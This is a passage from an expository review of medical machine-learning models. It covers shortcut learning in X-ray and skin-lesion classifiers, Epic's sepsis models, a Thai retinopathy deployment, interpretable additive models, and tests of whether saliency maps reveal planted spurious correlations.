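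According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable X-ray models, and shortcuts were a major reason. Better data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four collections for differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative X-rays. These differences appeared in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had curated.

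One of those three was BIMCV, which also supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, while the negative images came from a different collection. Combining collections can therefore create a shortcut that was absent from a collection on its own. The search covered only sharpness and contrast, so it could not rule out differences in markers or posture.

### Ink and scale bars on skin photographs

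Dermatologists in Germany measured how much surgical ink, the shortcut mentioned earlier, affects a skin cancer network. They tested it on 130 moles, 23 of which were melanomas. Without ink, the network flagged 22 melanomas and 17 of the 107 harmless moles. With ink, it flagged all 23 melanomas but also 58 harmless moles. When the dermatologists cropped the pictures, it again flagged all 23 melanomas, but only 3 harmless moles.

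The network could still rank marked moles fairly well. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink had mainly pushed the scores of harmless moles above a threshold that suited unmarked skin. A clinic that checked only the AUC would have seen a small loss and missed that false alarms had more than tripled.

The same group, including Winkler, Sies and Fink, then tested scale bars, the small rulers that some imaging equipment adds to a picture. Four types of bar sharply increased false alarms. The network flagged more than half of the harmless moles with the mildest of the four, and all of them with the worst. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

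Explanations of individual predictions had linked the ink to the false alarms, but comparing pictures with and without ink was enough to establish the effect. This comparison required no access to the network's parameters, though someone had to suspect the ink first, which is easier for a dermatologist who uses it every day than for a programmer who receives finished photographs. Winkler and colleagues advised clinics to leave scale bars out of pictures intended for such a network unless its developers have taken measures against the effect.

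### What counted as sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a black box because it was proprietary, although its form was simple by the standards of machine learning. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe it as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

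Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could have helped most.

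The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the difference to the training labels. Epic had identified sepsis cases partly from hospital bills, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. To measure whether it could warn doctors of sepsis they had not yet recognised, Singh and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis and discarded any score that came after a doctor had acted.

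Epic had answered a different question, and Singh did not accuse it of miscalculating. A held-out test with the same labels would have confirmed the company's figures, however many patients it included. A test at another hospital might also have confirmed them if the testers had again used bills and treatment times to decide who had sepsis and when. The Michigan researchers found the problem in external data only because they used their own definition of sepsis.

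The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other symptoms of very sick patients.

### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the original. Each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

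Wong and colleagues evaluated both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. For comparison, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each site so that the new version detected 60% of cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate among scored patients | Threshold needed (0 to 100) | AUC | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
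|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

Michigan could not have used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, because it needed one as low as 14 to detect 60% of its cases. The last column also depends on how common sepsis is. Of every 1,000 patients scored at Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163, so only 25 of 188 alarms were correct. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

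Epic did state one condition for the new version, that scores in the first hour are unreliable unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases detected at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. The share of cases affected depended on how quickly each hospital could test blood, so Epic could not have given a single figure for every customer.

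Part of the old labelling problem also remains in the evaluation. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics and there were signs of organ damage, so anyone whose sepsis went entirely untreated would count as not having it. To check whether the model flagged sepsis before the doctors acted, they ignored any score that came after the first relevant order. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the typical correct alarm came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the site. They did not examine whether the warnings saved lives.

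It also cannot show how well the model works at a new hospital without adjustment, because all four sites had already tuned it on their own patients. The new version's success is evidence that a vendor can fix a model after outsiders find its faults, but it is less clear which change helped, because Epic changed the type of model as well as addressing earlier criticisms of its method.

Another sepsis model, TREWS, lost some accuracy outside its original data but remained useful. *Transforming sepsis management* reports an AUC of 0.97 in internal tests and 0.88 in a prospective test of about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. About 27% of its alarms were correct.

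### An accurate model in a Thai clinic

Diabetic patients need regular photographs of the retina to catch damage before it affects their sight. In Thailand, nurses took the photographs and sent them to eye specialists, who typically replied within one or two weeks. Google developed a network that could give a result almost at once.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The nurses had hoped it would improve their diagnoses, and some wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their judgement. But the network was trained on high-quality images, and its developers had designed the system to reject any image that was not clear enough. An MIT Technology Review article on the study reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images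 taken at the clinics, because the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

The system told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some patients had no car or could not easily take time off work, and nurses thought many of these visits were unnecessary. The system also had to upload each image, which took a long time at clinics with slow internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

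Refusing to judge a blurred image is sensible, because guessing would be more dangerous. But the developers wrongly assumed that clinics would usually produce clear images and that rejected patients could easily go elsewhere. An accuracy test could not have revealed this mistake. In an earlier test on 25,326 retinal images from Thailand's national screening programme, a network of this kind missed fewer cases than human graders. That test included only images good enough to grade, so it could not show how many the system would reject.

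The network remained accurate in use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients whom the Thai programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked each image as a precaution, so no patient depended on the network alone. The network's overall accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. It detected 91.4% of those cases, while the specialists detected 84.8%, and the two had almost the same rate of false alarms.

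The practical problems lasted longer. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in a medical journal, says that slow connections and difficulties with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions. The technology could therefore be highly accurate on the images it accepted and still fail some patients.

### Reading the model or testing it elsewhere

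Epic's first sepsis model is the case where reading the model would have helped most. It used antibiotics as an input, so doctors who saw a published list of inputs could have guessed that some alerts would come after a colleague had already begun treatment. They would not have found the problem with billing codes, because a model's weights contain no record of how its developers decided which patients had sepsis. To reveal that problem, Epic would have had to publish a description of its training data, which it could have done just as easily for a neural network.

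For the image models, the useful evidence came from the pictures and the places where people took them. DeGrave and colleagues' explanations pointed to the markers, so looking at how a network responds to an image helped somewhat. But a radiologist who compared the two collections before training could have seen the same markers. In Thailand the network's parameters were irrelevant because the problems were the lighting, the internet connection and the distance to the next clinic.

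External tests found more, although a single one can be misleading. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside evaluations of Epic's first model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Depending on which evaluation it relied on, a hospital could have concluded that Epic's own figures were right or that the model was no better than guessing. Differences in patients probably explain part of the range, and differences in how researchers defined sepsis and counted alerts may explain some of the rest. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients, but report that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

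## Do interpretable models expose their assumptions?

Advocates of interpretable models often cite a case from the 1990s, in which researchers read a pneumonia model and found a dangerous assumption before any patient's treatment depended on the model. But the researchers noticed the assumption because it contradicted what doctors already knew, and a readable model helps less with false assumptions that look plausible.

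### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project involving several institutions to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

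The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. This contradicted medical knowledge but was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk. The rule therefore depended on the assumption that asthmatics would keep receiving intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have violated that assumption by sending asthmatics home.

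The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar patterns the networks might contain. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

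The asthma rule would have done well on a held-out test, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. It might also have done well on another hospital's records, if that hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have exposed the problem, but only by putting asthmatics at risk.

### Reading and editing one curve

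Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and has 46 inputs, from age and medical history to blood tests. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σfⱼ(xⱼ) + Σfᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here y is 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts this probability to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline shared by all patients. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ covers two inputs together, and a doctor can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

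The training algorithm first fits a curve for each feature, then looks for pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors. In the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One combines age with cancer and adds the most risk for the youngest cancer patients.

The age curve shows the patient's age on the horizontal axis and the risk score on the vertical axis. The score is about −0.27 for patients under 50, passes zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. Suppose a 45-year-old patient's scores and the baseline add up to −2.2, which means a risk of death of about 10%. For an 86-year-old who is otherwise identical, the age score is 0.62 higher, so the total is −1.58 and the risk is 1/(1 + e^1.58), or about 17%. This calculation leaves out the pairs that involve age.

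The asthma term has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for everyone else, and it again lowered the risk for asthmatics. A doctor can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not push the predictions up or down overall. But so few asthmatics went without intensive care that there is little data for estimating how far asthma should raise the risk, and the doctor has to set that number from medical knowledge.

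A developer might instead remove asthma from the inputs and retrain the model. The problem could remain, because a correlated input such as chronic lung disease might take over part of asthma's effect.

The additive model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive treatment. The 1990s researchers had not recognised either pattern, so they were right to worry that there were others like the asthma rule.

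People reading the model still had to work out why these patterns existed. Intensive care was not among the inputs, so no curve could show that it was why asthmatics survived. A misleading pattern that agreed with doctors' expectations would have been much harder to notice.

The researchers did not have to sacrifice accuracy for readability. The table gives the AUCs for predicting pneumonia deaths and, in a second dataset, readmission to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost are black boxes that typically combine many decision trees.

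| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

Only about 470 of the pneumonia patients in the test set died, so the smaller differences in that column could be due to chance. The table includes no neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

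The model for hospital readmission is much harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts could not examine them all carefully. They propose showing a doctor the terms that contribute most to each patient's score. This explains individual predictions exactly, but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients could go unnoticed until one of those patients arrives.

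### Rudin's argument

Rudin's case for interpretable models begins with the weakness of post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matches the black box's predictions 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%. Even one that matches almost every prediction may rely on different inputs from the black box.

ProPublica, a news organisation, built a linear model to explain COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can match COMPAS scores fairly well even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* sets a lower standard for explanations, arguing that even an approximate one can help doctors understand how a black box behaves and make more accurate decisions with it.

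Rudin's reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist is an argument about the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

{f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}.

A developer can choose from the set of models whose error R(f) is at most R_min + ε, where R_min is the lowest error any available model achieves and ε is the extra error the developer will accept. Very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data, which suggests that this set is often large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a model simple enough to read. Rudin offers this as a reason to look for such a model, not as proof that one exists.

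The Rashomon set is essentially the same as the set F* that D'Amour and colleagues studied. They see a large set as a danger because its members can behave differently in new conditions, while Rudin sees it as an opportunity for experts to choose a model they understand. The two views are compatible. A readable model from the set may also rest on a false assumption that its held-out score does not reveal, but someone can look for that assumption by reading the model.

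Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid shows how interpreting a model's results can expose false assumptions. The records were messy, and some dated back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms the researchers tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The researchers made larger gains by using the results to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and then processing the data again.

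Complicated models can also go wrong because people enter the inputs incorrectly. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, considers COMPAS, for which staff enter 137 factors by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75.

Three-quarters of the surveys would therefore contain a mistake. Rudin's if-then rules for predicting arrest need only three inputs, so their figure would be about 3%. Not every mistake changes the result, but Rudin cites Glenn Rodriguez, who did not get parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

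This is mainly an argument against long questionnaires. At the same error rate, 37% of patients would have at least one mistake among the pneumonia model's 46 inputs, even though anyone can read that model. A neural network that receives images directly from a camera requires no typing. Readability does help a person who doubts a score to check the calculation.

### Are interpretable models as accurate?

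Recent comparisons largely support Rudin for data in tables, where each column is something people understand, such as age or income. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a later version of Caruana's additive model, had the best average rank, at 2.75. Two leading black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 2.80 and 3.20. LightGBM was slightly ahead on the 24 real-world datasets, with an AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080 for the explainable boosting machine, which did better on the 16 artificial datasets.

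In the same comparison, two versions of a method designed to produce smaller models had AUCs about 0.006 and 0.014 lower than the leading models. That loss may be acceptable for a model that a doctor can check in full, but it means the most accurate interpretable model may not be the easiest to read.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that an explainable boosting machine beat XGBoost on a collection of datasets with numerical outcomes, although its authors still see a general gap between interpretable and black-box models. They used a large pretrained model to choose which pairs of inputs to include, so a black box can help developers build a readable model. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a neural network designed to show the separate effect of each input performed about as well as the black-box network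 it was based on.

Results were also close in a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which was 73.8% accurate on data from about 10,000 loan applicants. The best black box in Rudin's comparison was 73% accurate.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing to a person, so a separate curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin's collaborators designed networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To recognise a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, the network finds patches that resemble a typical head, throat or feathers of that species, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks the team built them from. The team later made a similar network for breast lesions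 in mammograms. This evidence comes from the method's designers, and there is less of it than for data in tables.

When a network classifies images by matching patches, people can see which patches it matched, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have revealed the shortcuts in the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, such as the word "portable" on some images. It might have revealed that word, but other parts of the images also indicated the hospital. A radiologist who saw the network match two ordinary-looking patches of lung would have no reason to suspect that the match depended on which hospital took the images.

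### Adding doctors' knowledge to a black box

Developers can sometimes correct a model's behaviour without making the whole model readable. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Jacqueline Vallon and colleagues used records of 85,432 patients to predict whether patients would be alive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. They used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The model sometimes predicted better survival for a patient with a more advanced tumour than for an otherwise identical patient, which doctors considered wrong.

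The researchers asked five clinicians how each input should affect survival. From the answers, and further discussion with one clinician, they chose nine inputs for which an increase should never improve predicted survival, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of the protein PSA. A model trained to obey these nine constraints had an AUC of 0.77, the same as without them. When the researchers trained models on only 100 or 200 patients, the constraints improved accuracy. When they reversed the constraints, so that a more advanced tumour could only improve predicted survival, accuracy fell whatever the size of the training set.

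A model could match the doctors' judgment on the prostate data and score just as well. The asthma pattern is different because it held for both the training and the test patients. Forcing the pneumonia model to treat asthma as a danger would probably lower its score on the test patients slightly, even though it would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit. A developer who accepted only corrections that did not lower accuracy would leave the asthma rule in place.

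Constraints also cover only the relationships someone thinks to specify. A survey of doctors might well have caught the asthma problem, but perhaps not the chest pain problem. With an additive model, readers can see every curve, including those nobody thought to check.

Vallon and colleagues then tested whether doctors could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. For each of 216 patients, a clinician saw a bar chart of each model's five most important inputs and chose the better prediction. The six clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more (p = 0.031). The study was small, and the charts were post-hoc explanations of individual predictions. Even so, doctors who can say how a model should behave may not notice when it doesn't behave that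 way.

### What a readable model leaves out

The pneumonia model's heart-rate curve is easy to read but misleading. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the curve continues across that range. If a hospital connected the model to bedside monitors that reported the actual rate, most patients would fall in the range without data, and the model would still score them.

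Caruana and colleagues found the gap because they investigated an odd shape in the curve. For actual use, they planned to show how many patients each part of a curve was based on. They also drew error bars, which are wide above age 90, where there are few patients. The age curve falls after 100, but given the error bars, this drop may not be real.

A chart for each input cannot reveal every gap, because two ordinary values can form an unusual combination. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used such a combination to test whether people notice a readable model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

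The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's predicted price was much too high. In the first experiment, participants who saw the formula corrected this price less than those who did not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which divided all prices by ten to match those in the rest of the country.

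People who saw the formula for a version of the model with two inputs were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs, and they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its predictions.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference for this group, but it again made participants who had no warning worse at correcting the price.

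The participants were members of the public who used a simple model for a few minutes, so doctors or engineers might do better with a model they know well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that the model's readability helped them design the experiment. They could see from the formula that it would overprice apartments with too many bathrooms, which would have been harder to discover in a black box. The formula helped the researchers look for failures in advance, but it didn't help participants notice one while making a decision.

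### Reliability before understanding

Some philosophers and researchers think that evidence that a model works matters more than understanding how it works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes this view and then criticises it. Its best-known defender, Alex John London, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that if a less accurate model means more missed diagnoses, a general preference for simple models is "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else that makes up for it.

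Understanding can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed it was wrong. Forecasters already trust AI hurricane models because of their track record.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people need to be able to run a model whenever they like, on whatever inputs they choose, so that they can collect evidence about how it behaves without seeing inside it. Someone with this access to the pneumonia networks could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compared the predicted risks. A computer could repeat the comparison for all 46 inputs and every pair of them, which would recover much of what Caruana's curves show. These comparisons could still miss a pattern that depends on three or more inputs together. Shen's condition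 also rules out secret models that outsiders cannot run.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, apply a similar idea to regulation. They propose that independent bodies test high-risk systems before and after release, but they would still require developers to explain a system where the benefits are significant and the cost is reasonable. They offer no new evidence that such testing would catch important failures.

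The comparison with medicines is imperfect because doctors in a drug trial give patients the drug and see what happens, whereas developers often test a prediction model on records of patients whose treatment it did not affect. The pneumonia networks did very well in such tests, but the tests could not show how patients would fare once a network influenced their care. London's standard would require a trial of the model in use. Reading the model first could keep a known danger out of that trial.

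Hatherley and colleagues add that an accurate prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it properly. Doctors may ignore a black box they do not trust, or misjudge when to overrule it, so a slightly less accurate model that they understand could save more lives. This is possible, but the apartment experiments show that understanding a model does not always help people use it well. Researchers can test whether it helps in a particular clinic by giving doctors the same predictions with and without the reasons for them.

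*Putting explainable AI in context* cites London for the point that interpretable models often take much longer to train. Rudin accepts that they can require more computing and expert time, but thinks this is a small burden compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that doctors and patients need explanations most while developers are building a tool and hospitals are introducing it. At that stage the tool has little track record, and a mistake like the asthma rule is still easy to correct.

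## Can explanations or internal inspection make an opaque network's assumptions visible?

Developers who work with images or language usually can't replace a neural network with a readable curve for each input, but they can try to explain its outputs after training or examine its internal computations. Such methods have exposed shortcuts, including the reliance on left and right markers that DeGrave and colleagues found in networks that read chest X-rays. To learn how often the methods miss a shortcut, researchers have tested them on networks with known flaws.

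### How a saliency map is made

A feature-attribution score is a number for how much one input, such as a pixel or a patient's age, contributed to a model's output. A saliency map displays the scores for all the pixels in an image as brighter and darker areas. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If S(x) is the network's score for a class such as "pneumonia", given an image x, the map is the gradient

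E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which has one value for each pixel.

The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an important feature. Suppose a hospital tag adds its brightness to the score, up to a maximum of 1. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is 0, so the map leaves the tag out, even though erasing the tag would lower the score by 1.

A method called Integrated Gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient over a series of images, from a blank baseline x̄ to the real image:

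E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

As the tag brightens from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the series and 0 for the second. The average is ½, so the tag's attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is its full contribution.

Several other methods use gradients. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. Grad-CAM highlights the places where one of the network's last layers detects patterns that favour the class. Guided Backpropagation calculates the gradient back through the network in the usual way, but discards negative values at each layer.

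### Maps from randomised networks

A saliency map can look convincing even if it reflects little of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced its parameters with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, until nothing it had learned remained.

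The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should have. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Anyone using either of these two methods to look for faults would have seen much the same picture for a trained network as for a useless one.

Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. Randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. The formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets a score of 0, whatever the network has learned.

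In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp boundaries in a picture without using a trained model.

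Later work supports the distinction between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to parameter changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the two tests to networks that locate objects. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, some methods that failed had scored well on other quality measures.

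Developers now also use the test on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier that produces its own map of the important parts of a picture. Randomising the classifier's parameters changed the maps greatly, so the maps depend on what the network has learned. A method can pass this test and still give an explanation that is wrong or that would not help anyone notice a shortcut.

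### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on shortcuts they had planted. For one network, which estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

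To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images that the network had placed in other age groups. If more than 85% of the answers changed to "pre-puberty", they classed the network as defective. They classed a network as clean only if fewer than 10% of its answers changed for every shortcut and every class.

They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity and above 0.75 high similarity. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

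| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective and clean networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

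The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it, less strongly, when the network ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have rejected a sound network.

The last row covers a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and happens to look at images without one, where no map can highlight it. For three of the methods, the defective network's maps were only weakly similar to the clean network's, but a developer with just one network has no second set of maps to show that the first is unusual. The methods did worse with the blurred background, which they could not reliably reveal even when the researchers knew about it.

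*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view, arguing that some explanations may effectively reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation, but a user would still have to recognise the difference the measure detects.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept a person has chosen, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It missed the blur, and did not indicate a problem when the planted shortcut was not among the concepts tested. Another method ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction, but helps only if someone chooses a test image that contains the shortcut.

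The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median answers for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
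| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who both knew about possible shortcuts and saw the TCAV results tended to reject the classifier. A warning without an explanation did not change the median.

The researchers' own check was more direct than any of these explanations. They added the tag and counted how many answers changed, much as the dermatologists compared moles with and without ink. A saliency map is most valuable when it gives someone a new suspicion to check in this way.

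### Do explanations protect doctors from a biased model?

An explanation can also reveal the problem without helping. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. The clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Six of the cases came with a model's prediction, and only some clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

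In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points from the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

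Unlike the developers in the hospital-tag experiment, these clinicians could see the evidence. But each saw only a few predictions, so they had little chance to notice a pattern across patients. They might have done better with training or with a model they used every day, though the experiment can't show whether they would.

Explanations may add little even when a model is accurate. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant.

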